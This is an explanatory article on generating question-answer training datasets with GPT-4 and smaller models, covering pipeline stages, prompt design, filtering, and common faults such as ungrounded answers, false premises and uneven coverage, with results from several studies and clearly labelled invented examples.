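# Question-answer training data generated by GPT-4: quality control and inherited errors

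## What is a question-answer dataset written by GPT-4?

A question-answer dataset is a collection of questions, each stored with the answer a model should give. Developers use these datasets to train and test language models. People used to write most of the pairs by hand, but since 2023 many developers have used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released on March 14 of that year, or the stronger models that followed it to write them.

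A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on example inputs and the outputs it should give for them. The model that writes the question-answer pairs is called the generator, and the model that a developer then fine-tunes on them is called the student.

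Take this short source passage, invented for the purpose and containing one deliberate mistake:

> Kilimanjaro, the highest mountain in Africa, stands in Kenya. It has three volcanic cones: Kibo, Mawenzi and Shira. Hans Meyer and Ludwig Purtscheller reached its summit in 1889.

A developer gives GPT-4 a passage and asks it to write a question that the passage answers, followed by the answer. For a passage about Kilimanjaro, GPT-4 might return the question "What are the names of Kilimanjaro's three cones?" with the answer "Kibo, Mawenzi and Shira". A working pipeline has more steps, but its core is this request, repeated over thousands of passages.

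### What the pairs are for

Developers put such pairs to different uses, and the use decides which mistakes matter.

Some datasets train a student model to find answers in a supplied text, as a help-desk program does after looking up the right page of a manual. Each training input contains the passage and the question, and the training output is the answer.

Others want the student to learn the contents of the documents and recall them later without the text. They therefore leave out the passage and give the question alone as input, so the student can answer only from its parameters, the numbers that training changes.

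Developers can also use a pair to test a system. They keep the pair out of the training data, give the finished system the question, and compare its reply with the stored answer.

### Three kinds of fault

The Kilimanjaro passage is enough to show what can be wrong with a pair.

| Question | Answer in the dataset | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the names of Kilimanjaro's three cones? | Kibo, Mawenzi and Shira | Yes | Yes |
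| How high is Kilimanjaro? | 5,895 meters | No | Yes |
| In what year did Meyer and Purtscheller reach the summit? | 1887 | No | No |
| In which country does Kilimanjaro stand? | Kenya | Yes | No |
| Which cone is the hardest to climb? | Mawenzi | No | Depends on the route |

An answer is grounded if the source passage fully supports it. The height of 5,895 meters is correct but ungrounded, because the passage gives no height and the generator supplied the figure from its own earlier training. This pair does no harm if the developer wants a student model to recall facts. It is a bad example for a student that should answer only from the passage, because it rewards using outside information. The date 1887 is worse because it is false and contradicts the passage.

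"Kenya" has the opposite problem. The passage fully supports it, but Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania. This is a factual error, a claim that is false whatever the passage says, and the generator copied it from the passage. A check that only compares answers with passages will miss it. How much that matters again depends on how the pair is used. A model trained to answer from a passage still learns to report what the passage says, which is correct for that task, but a model trained to recall facts learns a false one. In an answer key, the pair causes any system that correctly answers "Tanzania" to be marked wrong.

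The question in the last row of the table is faulty. The passage has no information about how hard the cones are to climb, so it cannot support any answer. Other questions are ambiguous. "When did they reach it?" is clear beside the text about Meyer and Purtscheller, but a student that sees only the question cannot tell who "they" are. Unanswerable questions can be useful in training if the stored answer is some form of "the passage does not say", but attaching a confident answer to them does harm.

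### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Machine-written question-answer pairs are older than GPT-4. The best-known early demonstration is *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (Puri, Spring and colleagues, 2020), a project of the chip company Nvidia. It used SQuAD1.1, a standard dataset whose training part holds 87,599 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph, so a model only has to find it there. The usual score is exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a human reference answer. A second score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words.

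Their method needed three specialized models before any student model was trained. The first picked out a phrase in a passage that could serve as an answer. The second, built on OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 design, wrote a question to fit the phrase. The third tried to answer the question from the passage, and they kept the pair only if its answer matched the original phrase. This test is now called a round-trip check.

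In the most ambitious version of the experiment, the passages were synthetic too. Puri and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia and used it to generate 480 megabytes of imitation articles, from which they made 17.4 million question-answer pairs. A student model with 345 million parameters, trained only on those pairs, reached an exact match score of 88.4, compared with 87.7 for the same model trained on the human-written questions. The human data gave a slightly higher F1 score, 94.0 against 93.9.

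The result is less impressive given that the synthetic set was about two hundred times as large as the human one. When the team compared roughly 42,500 questions from each source, using the same human-chosen answers, training on their largest model's questions produced an exact match score of 84.9, compared with 86.3 for the human questions. Human-written questions were still better training data at equal volume, and the synthetic set made up the difference through its size.

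All three models that made the question-answer pairs had been trained on the human-written SQuAD1.1, although the preprint's abstract contains the phrase "no access to human supervision". That training mattered a lot, because matching the kinds of phrase that SQuAD's human authors pick as answers added 19.8 points of exact match. Puri and colleagues dropped the phrase from the abstract when they published the paper at a conference later that year.

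The team ran the same procedure on real Wikipedia articles and again got an exact match of 88.4. GPT-2's imitation articles may contain false statements, and the pipeline did not check them for accuracy, yet the student model trained on them scored just as well. So false passages need not prevent a model from learning reading comprehension. The experiment did not test recall of facts from memory, because a SQuAD question always comes with its paragraph.

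The team also found that the student model's exact-match score rose from 76.6 to 84.9 as the question-writing model grew from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The larger models helped because they wrote better questions. Given a paragraph about Albert Einstein, the smallest model generated "Which two concepts made Einstein's post on quantum mechanics relevant?", which is unanswerable. The largest generated a question about which theory "he" had indirectly contributed to through his work with the photon. The paragraph gives the answer, quantum field theory, but a reader without the paragraph would have to guess who "he" was.

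This process, in which one model is trained on another's writing, happened once. Repeating it over many generations can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or diversity.

With GPT-4, a developer no longer had to train one model to choose answers and another to write questions. A prompt describing the wanted pairs was enough, and rewording the prompt changed their style or difficulty. Most of the work moved from training models to writing instructions and checking the output. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that the model was open to paying customers of its API, which lets a developer's own programs send prompts and receive text. ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) reports that existing customers got access on July 6, 2023, and that new customers were to follow by the end of that month.

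OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as "not fully reliable" and reports that it "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. A hallucination, loosely defined, is a fluent claim that is false or unsupported. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token, on public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that steers a model toward responses that people rate highly. The company did not disclose the model's size or how it put the training data together, so when GPT-4 adds a detail that the passage lacks, as with Kilimanjaro's height, a dataset developer cannot trace where the detail came from.

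### Where GPT-4 stands at the end of 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and from the API on October 23, 2026. The notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, dated April 22, 2026, also covered the later variant GPT-4 Turbo and customers' fine-tuned copies of GPT-4. OpenAI plans to shut down two closely related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on January 14, 2027. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date, so a few private users could still have access to GPT-4.

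A developer can still fine-tune a new student model on pairs that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, but most people can no longer rerun GPT-4 to see if it repeats a mistake or to replace a bad batch. OpenAI also sold at least five dated versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so a dataset description that gives only the name "GPT-4" doesn't identify which version wrote the pairs.

OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute for GPT-4. This advice is for customers in general, and dataset makers can choose another model or company. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26.

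Generating question-answer pairs now costs much less than it did with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists a price of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and a limit of 8,192 tokens on what the model can process at once. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Suppose a developer makes 100,000 requests, each with 500 tokens of passage and instructions and 200 tokens of generated questions and answers. GPT-4 would have cost $2,700, while Luna would cost $15, not counting any extra tokens it uses for reasoning. At Luna's price, a developer who pays people to check the pairs will spend nearly the whole budget on checking.

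### What OpenAI allows

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals and took effect on January 1, 2026, users own the model's output but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The terms also forbid extracting output automatically, so users may not run a script against ChatGPT to collect question-answer pairs. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain both bans for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

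Most datasets come through the API, which is covered by a separate business agreement. The May 2025 version banned using output to develop competing AI models, with two exceptions. Customers could train models whose main purpose is to sort or classify data, as long as nobody distributed or sold those models to third parties. They could also use output to fine-tune OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. The policy tracker ConductAtlas lists a newer version dated January 1, 2026, and a developer who plans to rely on either exception should check that it still appears there.

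The 2025 agreement defines many terms but not "compete". A company that sells a general chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers is presumably competing. The wording does not settle whether a hospital is competing when it fine-tunes a small open model on question-answer pairs about its own leaflets.

The exception for OpenAI's own models is also becoming less useful, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never used the service can no longer start, and remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027.

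OpenAI's contracts clearly make users responsible for checking accuracy. Individual users must evaluate output before they use or share it, with human review where appropriate. The 2025 agreement for business customers makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether the output is accurate and fit for the purpose. Dataset makers were therefore responsible for catching GPT-4's mistakes, such as a statement that Kilimanjaro is in Kenya.

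## How does a model turn documents into question-answer pairs?

A developer turns web pages or files into readable passages and decides what to ask about them, a model writes the question-answer pairs, and the developer then removes the bad ones. *Genie* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024), from IBM's research lab in Israel, divides this work into preparation, generation and filtering. It used the open models Falcon-40B and Llama-2-70B as generators, so its results do not show how well GPT-4 performs, but pipelines that use GPT-4 have the same three stages.

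A developer can also make other exercises from a document, and *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with question-answer pairs. Student models retained 48% of the facts after training on questions or fill-in-the-blank sentences, but only 17% after translation exercises and 20% after converting text to JSON, a format for structured data. Questions therefore seem worth the extra work when a student model has to recall facts later.

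### Cleaning and cutting the text

The Genie team built one of its datasets from raw Wikipedia pages. Its software loaded each page as a browser would, removed headers, footers and sidebars, and converted the rest to a plain-text format that keeps headings, lists and tables. It then used the page's table of contents to split the text into passages.

Even so, crawled text produced worse pairs than text that people had selected. The team also ran Genie on passages that annotators had picked from Wikipedia for Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. Reviewers found 91% of the resulting questions clear, compared with 67% of the filtered questions from the crawled pages.

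Cleaning can also remove facts the student model needs. In *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a Microsoft study of Wikipedia articles about sports, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) dropped sections that consisted entirely of tables. Sports articles present many of their results in tables, and the generator cannot write questions about results that appear only in the dropped sections.

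Passage length is a compromise. *D-SCoRE* (Zhou, Li and Liang, 2025) used passages of 100 to 200 words. A passage of that size usually has one topic, and a checker can compare an answer with it quickly. But it may open with "It" or "the committee", so that the generator has to infer what the word refers to. Short passages also rule out questions that link facts from distant parts of a document. Splitting documents at headings helps, and so does putting the document's title into the prompt. Mecklenburg and colleagues named the sporting event in every request.

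Some developers know what task they want but have no documents. Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *CRAFT Your Dataset*, start from 8 or 32 hand-written examples and search 383 million web documents for similar texts. The generator turns these texts into training examples.

### Choosing what to ask

The easiest method is to give the model a passage and let it choose what to ask about. Mecklenburg and colleagues compared this with listing the facts first, using GPT-4 for both methods.

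The team used five Wikipedia articles about sporting events of 2023 and one about the 2018 men's soccer World Cup. The student model was also GPT-4, in a version whose training data ended in September 2021, so most of the 2023 material was new to it. In the fixed-volume design, the team asked GPT-4 for question-answer pairs about a section until the pairs together were ten times as long as the section. In the fact-list design, GPT-4 first broke each section into "atomic facts", statements as simple as possible, and then wrote ten pairs about each one. It could reply "SKIP" if a fact was too vague or had little to do with the event.

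In the fixed-volume sets, about 20% of the facts had no question even when the set was ten times as long as the source, while one fact had more than 25. These figures are estimates, because the team counted a fact as covered when a similarity score between the fact and a pair passed a threshold. Even so, GPT-4 covered the facts very unevenly, and asking for more pairs did not correct this.

Fine-tuning on a fixed-volume set the same length as the source more than doubled the student's accuracy on each of the 2023 events. Larger sets helped further, but for some articles the gains nearly stopped. Increasing the set from five to ten times the source length raised the score for the college basketball tournament by only 1% in relative terms. The fact-list sets gave steadier gains.

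Test questions that GPT-4 had chosen freely overstated the fixed-volume students' performance because they had the same gaps as the training questions. At five times the source length, the students' scores on the 2023 events were 13% to 37% lower, in relative terms, on a test that covered every listed fact.

The study does not prove that listing facts is the better design. At the same nominal size, the fact-list sets held roughly twice as many tokens, so some of their advantage may come from more text. GPT-4 also wrote the test questions and graded the answers. Still, the missing 20% is a good enough reason to list the facts first if the student has to recall whole documents. Neither design beat retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, so it makes sense to try retrieval before fine-tuning a model to memorize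 anything.

Breaking text into single facts can also introduce errors. GPT-4 extracted the fact "Peru last appeared in 1982" from the 2018 World Cup article, although Peru played in the 2018 tournament. The article presumably gave 1982 as Peru's last appearance before that tournament, but the sentence became false without that context. The method then called for ten question-answer pairs about it.

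The choice of questions should also depend on how the dataset will be used. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tests how well commercial fine-tuning services teach new facts. It built its news dataset by having a model write questions that make sense without the article, then deleting every question that GPT-4o could already answer, which left 277 pairs. Deleting such questions would be a mistake when training a student model to read a supplied text, because it can still practice reading on familiar subjects.

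Zhou and colleagues ask for two kinds of question about each passage. The answer to an explicit question appears in the text, while an implicit question requires the student to combine statements or draw a conclusion. Implicit questions give practice in reasoning but are harder to check, because the checker has to follow the reasoning to know if the answer is right. *Structure-aware Domain Knowledge Injection for Large Language Models* (2024) organizes a subject into a tree of topics and makes some of its pairs from paths with two or more branches, to get questions that span several points.

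### Writing the prompt

Genie's prompt consists of a short instruction, four sample passages, each with a question and answer, and the new passage. The instruction is to write a question-answer pair "grounded in the main point of the document" without adding information. The samples were essential because Falcon-40B had not been trained to follow instructions and could only continue a pattern.

Later generators can work from rules alone. The D-SCoRE prompt consists of a long list of requirements and an output template, with no worked examples. The model must avoid vague pronouns, give the most specific answer available, and write a paraphrase of each question that shares at most 40% of its words.

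Examples convey tone and length better than rules do, because both are hard to describe. But examples take up space in every request, and the generator may copy their subject matter along with their style. Ziegler and colleagues reduce that risk by drawing three examples at random from their pool each time. Enlarging the pool from 8 to 32 raised their student model's accuracy on biology questions from 74.3% to 79.9%, but changed results on the common-sense, medical and summarization tasks by less than a point. A developer can reasonably start with eight examples and use the time saved to read the output.

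The generator's sampling settings also affect the pairs. The Genie team always took the most likely next token, which tends to keep an answer close to the passage but gives the same pair each time the prompt is repeated. Mecklenburg and colleagues needed many different questions about the same text, so they set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to 1.

Prompting in several stages, as in the fact-list design, is not always worth the extra work. *SPA* (2026) compares methods of generating text that teaches a model new facts. It found that multi-stage prompting sometimes beat simple methods, but that the advantage could disappear after careful tuning of the prompts.

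### Writing the answers

Most of these pipelines, including Genie, generate the question and answer in a single request. This costs little, and the answer usually fits the question, but a misreading of the passage can affect both, producing a pair that looks consistent but is wrong. To help catch such errors, a developer can use a separate request to answer the question from the passage alone and compare the two answers, as Puri and colleagues did with their round-trip check.

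*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 more narrowly, to write the reasoning that leads from a question to its answer. The questions and verified answers came from existing datasets. GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, was given the question, the documents and the correct answer, and asked to include word-for-word quotations from the documents in its reasoning. For programming questions, the existing data already included reasoning. RAFT's results therefore cannot show how well GPT-4 writes questions or finds answers.

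The student was Llama-2-7B, a small open model. Adding reasoning to its training answers raised its score from 25.6 to 35.3 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Its score on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, rose from 68.3 to 73.3. On one of three sets of programming questions, its score fell from 86.6 to 85.0. Reasoning helped in most cases, but it made the answers longer and added more statements to check.

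RAFT's main idea is to include irrelevant passages in the training data, because a search program often returns irrelevant text along with the right page. Zhang and colleagues trained the student on one relevant document mixed with four irrelevant ones, and it scored 35.3 on HotpotQA. A student trained on questions and answers without any documents scored 4.4 when it received documents at test time, partly because it had not been trained to use them. The benefit was much smaller on two of the programming sets, where RAFT beat a student that received no documents at all by 0.3 points or less. On HotpotQA, the older commercial model GPT-3.5 scored 41.5 when given the documents, higher than RAFT.

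The team also removed the relevant document from some training examples. Depending on the dataset, students did best when 40% to 100% of the examples included it. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025), which uses RAFT for comparison, picks this share for each dataset by measuring the student's errors on held-out examples.

Examples with no relevant document train the student to answer from memory rather than decline. The stored answer stays the same, and Zhang and colleagues say they want to force the student to memorize it. As they define the training data, the answer even keeps its quotations from the missing document. This training may help a student that will always work with the same collection of documents, but it is bad for a help-desk program that must not go beyond the page it is given.

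A developer who wants the student model to decline questions that a passage doesn't answer has to explicitly ask the generator for such questions. Pairing a passage with a question from another document is cheaper, but the student can learn to spot these mismatches from the topic alone. If too large a share of the training questions are unanswerable, the student may start declining questions it could answer.

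### A worked example

The passage below, like the hospital in it, is invented.

> Harrowmere Hospital lends heart monitors to patients who have had unexplained dizziness or fainting. A nurse fits the monitor at the cardiology clinic, and the patient wears it for 48 hours, including at night. The monitor is not waterproof, so patients should wash at a basin instead of taking a bath or shower. They should write down the time of any dizzy spell in the diary that comes with the monitor. Patients return the monitor and the diary to the clinic's front desk, which is open from 8 am to 6 pm, Monday to Friday. The hospital charges a $40 deposit and refunds it when the patient returns the monitor.

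A suitable prompt, placed before the passage, could be:

> Write four question-answer pairs about the hospital leaflet below. One should ask for a fact that the leaflet states. One should require at least two facts, with the reasoning before the answer. One should be a question that a patient might ask but the leaflet does not answer; reply to it with "The leaflet has no information about this." The last should cover a stated fact that the other pairs leave out. Use only the leaflet. Name the hospital and the device in every question, because the reader may not have the leaflet. Return JSON with the fields type, question, reasoning and answer.

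The table shows four pairs that a generator might return. The question about the deposit breaks one of the rules.

| Question | Stored answer | What it teaches a student that sees the leaflet | What it teaches a student that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a patient wear a heart monitor from Harrowmere Hospital? | 48 hours | To find a stated figure | This hospital's rule |
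| A nurse at Harrowmere Hospital fits a heart monitor at 9 am on a Thursday. When can the patient first return it after wearing it for the full time? | The 48 hours end at 9 am on Saturday. The front desk is closed at weekends, so the patient can return it on Monday at 8 am. | To combine two facts | Two rules and how they interact, or perhaps only the phrase "Monday at 8 am" |
| Can I fly while wearing a heart monitor from Harrowmere Hospital? | The leaflet has no information about this. | To decline when the text has no answer | To mention a leaflet it cannot see, even if another document answers the question |
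| How much is the deposit? | $40 | To find a stated figure | That deposits in general are $40 |

All four answers are grounded in the leaflet, so a check that compares them with it would pass them all. The first two pairs suit either kind of student. The question about flying belongs only in a dataset that includes the passages. The question about the deposit also works in that dataset, but a developer who removes the passages must rewrite it to name the hospital and the device.

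One question-answer pair is unlikely to be enough to teach a student model to recall the 48-hour rule from memory. Mecklenburg and colleagues compared two training runs of about equal length. Student models that saw ten differently worded pairs per fact three times did better on all six articles than those that saw five pairs six times, though on some articles the difference was only 3 to 5%.

### Filtering and storing the pairs

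Genie's filters reject pairs with missing parts or an unsuitable length, answers that a separate model classifies as unsupported by the passage, and answers that score low on a model that predicts human preferences. Reviewers compared samples of 100 questions from the crawled Wikipedia pages before and after filtering. The share of questions relevant to the passage rose from 67% to 92%, and the share of grounded answers rose from 53% to 76%, which still left almost a quarter ungrounded. The share of clear questions rose only from 63% to 67%. None of the filters checks whether a question is ambiguous, and better source passages improved clarity far more.

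The evidence for the "human parity" in the paper's title is mixed. One expert annotator saw human and synthetic questions side by side and, when the human ones came from ASQA, a carefully written dataset, took the synthetic question for the human one 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. The team also trained models on equal amounts of human and synthetic data. Flan-xl scored 28.2 for word overlap with the reference answers in ASQA's test when trained on pairs generated from Natural Questions passages, and 31.4 when trained on ASQA's own data. The synthetic pairs did keep its answers closer to the passage, which contained 79.3% of the words in them, against 67.5% with the ASQA data. With Llama-2-13B-Chat, ASQA's human data gave better results on both word overlap and the preference score. The synthetic pairs were a good substitute for expert writing but not equal to it.

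The developer should store each surviving pair with its source passage, the full prompt, the generator's exact version, the sampling settings and the date. If Harrowmere Hospital shortens the test to 24 hours, the developer can find every pair that came from the old leaflet. If a prompt turns out to cause a certain mistake, the developer can find the affected pairs. Published descriptions can omit such details. Mecklenburg and colleagues, for example, give the version of GPT-4 that they fine-tuned but call the generator only "base GPT-4".

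The stored passages also help keep training and test questions separate. A developer should hold back whole documents to test reading, but questions that test recall must cover facts from the training documents in new words. Mecklenburg and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which still allows a test question that differs from a training question by one word.

### What smaller generators can do

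Later pipelines often don't use GPT-4. CRAFT and D-SCoRE use small open models that a developer can run on local hardware, so OpenAI's restrictions on using its output do not apply. Zhou and colleagues produced about 1,160 pairs an hour on one consumer graphics card, using Qwen3-8B to write the pairs and DeepSeek-R1-7B to check them.

Ziegler and colleagues used Mistral 7B Instruct as the generator. In biology, a student model trained on 25,000 of its multiple-choice questions reached 80.4% accuracy, up from 65.7% with only the 32 hand-written examples. Training on 1,192 human-written questions from the same source as the test gave 92.7%. But on four other biology and medicine tests, the synthetic data did slightly better on average (66.5% against 65.8%), so much of the human data's lead came from its similarity to the first test. For recipes, quality fell as the dataset grew from 32 to 25,000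 examples, apparently because the search had to include less relevant documents.

The D-SCoRE results are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues trained two students on up to 26,936 synthetic pairs and compared them with students trained on 75,722 human-written pairs from SQuAD, the reading dataset that Puri and colleagues also used. The student with 4 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 78.0 when all its synthetic questions were implicit, compared with 76.3 with human data. The student with 8 billion parameters did better with human data, scoring 77.7 against a best synthetic score of 76.3.

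The smaller student scored 75.4 when two-thirds of the questions were implicit, 64.9 when five-sixths were, and 78.0 when all were, which is not the steady improvement the paper describes. The ten-point drop has no obvious cause, and Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. The small leads over human data therefore deserve little weight.

The choice of checker made a bigger difference. When Qwen3-8B did every step, including checking its own pairs, the smaller student's F1 score on SQuAD fell by as much as 32 points. The larger student lost at most 11 points, and it did slightly better without the outside checker when all the questions were explicit. DeepSeek-R1-7B had also written the incorrect answer options for the multiple-choice versions, so checking may not account for the whole difference.

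## What goes wrong while the pairs are being written?

A generator can choose the wrong things to ask about or write a bad answer. Reading a pair beside its source passage usually reveals a bad answer, but often doesn't reveal a bad choice of question. Every pair in a dataset can be correct even though half of a document has no questions and one table has forty. A developer therefore has to count how many questions cover each part of the documents, as well as read individual pairs.

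### What generators ask about

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how generators choose questions. It used open models instead of GPT-4, so its percentages describe only those models. Its three document collections were a research paper about Cartridges (a method for compressing documents into a form that a model can reuse), the medical records of ten patients from the LongHealth test, and 16 scientific papers from the QASPER dataset.

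The team used Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B to generate about 4,000 questions and requests on the Cartridges paper and 65,000 on each of the other collections. Some prompts called for factual questions, and others for summaries, data in a format such as JSON, practical uses of the material or a creative discussion. Qwen3-32B then picked out the exact words in the passage that each question depended on, so the team could see which parts of the text the questions had used.

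The questions eventually drew on 93% to 94% of the Cartridges paper, 76% to 86% of the medical records and 78% to 82% of the scientific papers. Most of that coverage came early, and later questions mostly drew on text that had already been used. With any one kind of prompt, much of the text therefore had either no questions or many. Varying the prompts had a limited benefit because different kinds of prompt often used the same text. In the Cartridges paper, 55% to 68% of the text used by either of two kinds of prompt was used by both. In the longer collections, the overlap was 39% to 46%. Mecklenburg and colleagues found GPT-4's coverage similarly uneven.

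Layout also affects which passages the questions draw on. The team put a banner above short, inconspicuous paragraphs from the Cartridges paper, calling each one the most important passage in the excerpt. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25.2% to 36.3%, although its content was the same. Headings, bold type and "key points" boxes add similar emphasis in real documents. The emphasized text may deserve the extra questions in a medical leaflet, but on a company's web page it may be a slogan.

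Leftover web markup had a much larger effect. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted copies of a block that looked like badly cleaned HTML, with made-up identifiers, numbers and repeated names, throughout each collection. They then generated questions with six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. On average, the inserted text was the subject of 85% of the questions generated from the Cartridges paper, 53% of those from the medical records and 62% of those from the scientific papers. Larger models were not reliably better. On the Cartridges paper, 92% of Qwen3-32B's questions were about the inserted text, compared with 83% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

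The team had designed the block to attract attention, so ordinary leftover text would probably do less damage. But the repetition is realistic, because a cookie notice or navigation menu appears on every page of a website. When a program cut passages at random from a collection containing 30 copies of the block, more than half of the passages included at least half of it. This kind of fault is easy to see once someone looks for it, because the dataset fills up with questions about file numbers and menu items.

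Assigning each question to a particular sentence in advance helped most, cutting the share of questions about the junk to 53%, 17% and 18% on the three collections. Asking for four different questions at once also helped, but less. The sentence method follows the same logic as the fact-list design that Mecklenburg and colleagues used with GPT-4, and it has a similar drawback, since a question tied to one sentence rarely connects facts from different places.

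### Questions with no support in the passage

Alimaskina and colleagues called a question or request "hallucinated" when Qwen3-32B could find no reliable support for it in the passage. The share of hallucinated questions and requests from the smaller generator, Qwen3-4B, ranged from 0.6% on the scientific papers to 13.3% on the Cartridges paper. The larger generator's share was much lower on the medical records (2.9% against 10.2%) but only slightly lower on the Cartridges paper (11.8%). In 13.8% of its output about that paper, Qwen3-4B also left a template placeholder where the name of a section should have been. The larger model left no placeholders, and a text search finds them immediately.

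These rates cover only the questions, because the judge model received the passage and the question but not the answer. A dataset with 0.6% hallucinated questions could still have many wrong answers. Qwen3-32B also judged its own output in half of the comparisons, although the team inspected a sample by hand and used GPT-5.5 as a second check.

The kind of request can matter more than the size of the model. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B generated 5,000 questions of each kind about a single table with 600 cells. Of the factual questions, 99.5% were grounded, and together they covered 504 of the cells. The hallucination rate was 48% for requests for summaries, 56% for practical uses, 63% for restructured data and 90% for creative discussion. A bare table has no sections to summarize and no argument to discuss, so the generator made them up. Adding prompt styles for variety would have added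 many unsupported questions to this dataset.

A question can also mention things that are in the passage but assume something about them that the passage does not support. *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a passage about early printing. The passage mentions a Taoist text inscribed with the name of Töregene Khatun, the wife of the Mongol ruler Ögedei. One generator asked who "the Mongol ruler" named on the work was. Human raters gave this question the lowest possible score for consistency with the passage, which calls her only a ruler's wife. She governed the empire as regent after Ögedei died, so the premise is historically defensible, but the passage does not support it.

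Other premises are invented. *YourBench* (2025), a system for making tests out of documents, includes a news report about an Idaho hearing on daycare rules, where a man described the death of his baby nephew. The small model Phi-4-mini generated a question about how the death had influenced the testimony. Because the question assumed an influence, the answer had to describe one, and it called the death a "pivotal moment" that moved the committee and strengthened the opposition. The report does not describe how the death affected the committee, which passed the bill.

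### Faults inside single pairs

The leaflet from the invented Harrowmere Hospital is enough to illustrate the common faults. The stored answers are in italics.

| Fault | Example | How it shows in a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Why must patients take the heart monitor off at night? *To rest the skin.* | The question assumes something that the passage contradicts or never mentions. |
| Question that needs the passage | What should they bring back with it? *The diary.* | "They" and "it" refer to nothing once the passage is gone. |
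| Answer given away | Patients must wash at a basin, so where should they wash? *At a basin.* | The question already contains the answer. |
| Near-duplicates | How long do patients wear the monitor? / For how many hours do patients keep the monitor on? *48 hours.* | Many questions have the same answer and depend on the same sentence. |
| Answer from memory | What does the monitor record? *The heart's electrical activity.* | The answer is true, but no sentence in the passage supports it. |
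| Incomplete answer | When is the front desk open? *From 8 am to 6 pm.* | The answer drops a condition, here "Monday to Friday". |
| Two correct options | Which of these must the patient return: the monitor, the diary, the basin or the leaflet? *The monitor.* | Careful readers split between two options. |

*ErrEval* (2026), a method for scoring generated questions, uses a longer list of faults that includes bad grammar, unfinished sentences and needless copying from the passage. These are less of a worry with GPT-4, whose questions are nearly always fluent, but that fluency makes the other faults harder to notice.

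The YourBench prompt bans phrases such as "according to the document" to avoid questions that depend on the passage. The ban removes the obvious cases, but not questions like "What did the committee decide?", which contain no banned phrase and still make no sense without the passage.

Questions that give away their answers teach a student model to copy from the question, and they inflate scores when used in a test. In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the open model Llama-3.3-70B to write short scenarios with questions about how a person would behave, and found that some answers could be copied from the scenario. Their checks for this and several other faults removed about 40% of the question-answer samples. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo for questions about what a negative statement in a passage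 implies. It often made a related mistake, restating the negation in the question, and rejecting such questions was crucial to getting usable ones.

Even the valid questions in that study were mostly easier than human-written ones. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.1% of the generated negation questions, compared with 69.8% of the human-written questions about the same kind of passage. This matters most to developers building a test, but a training set of easy questions also gives a student model little practice in reasoning.

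Rewording a question helps the student model memorize the fact, so near-duplicates are a fault only when they take the place of questions about other facts.

### Faults in the answer

When a passage contains nothing useful, the generator may answer from what it learned in training. Breuer and Meyer (2025), in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, a bachelor's thesis from Zurich, checked 75 pairs that GPT-4o had written from course documents. Twenty of the pairs came from passages that were very short or empty because the software had split the documents badly. The thesis's percentages imply that only about 8 of those 20 pairs were grounded in their passages, yet about 14 were correct. GPT-4o's training evidently covered the subject well enough to produce good answers without the text. With a company's private documents, which that training did not cover, the same behavior would produce guesses.

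The supporting quotation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the generators in YourBench, correctly answered that a woman in a news story had four children but quoted the next sentence, which says only that she was always positive. Human reviewers rejected the pair. That was the right decision if the student model is supposed to learn to cite its sources, because the pair would train it to quote nearby sentences whether or not they support the answer.

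Some models write questions that they then answer incorrectly. Manivannan, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *ClimaQA*, used the older GPT-3.5-turbo to write multiple-choice questions from climate textbooks. The same model got about 25% of them wrong even when given the textbook passages, often because the question was scientifically inaccurate.

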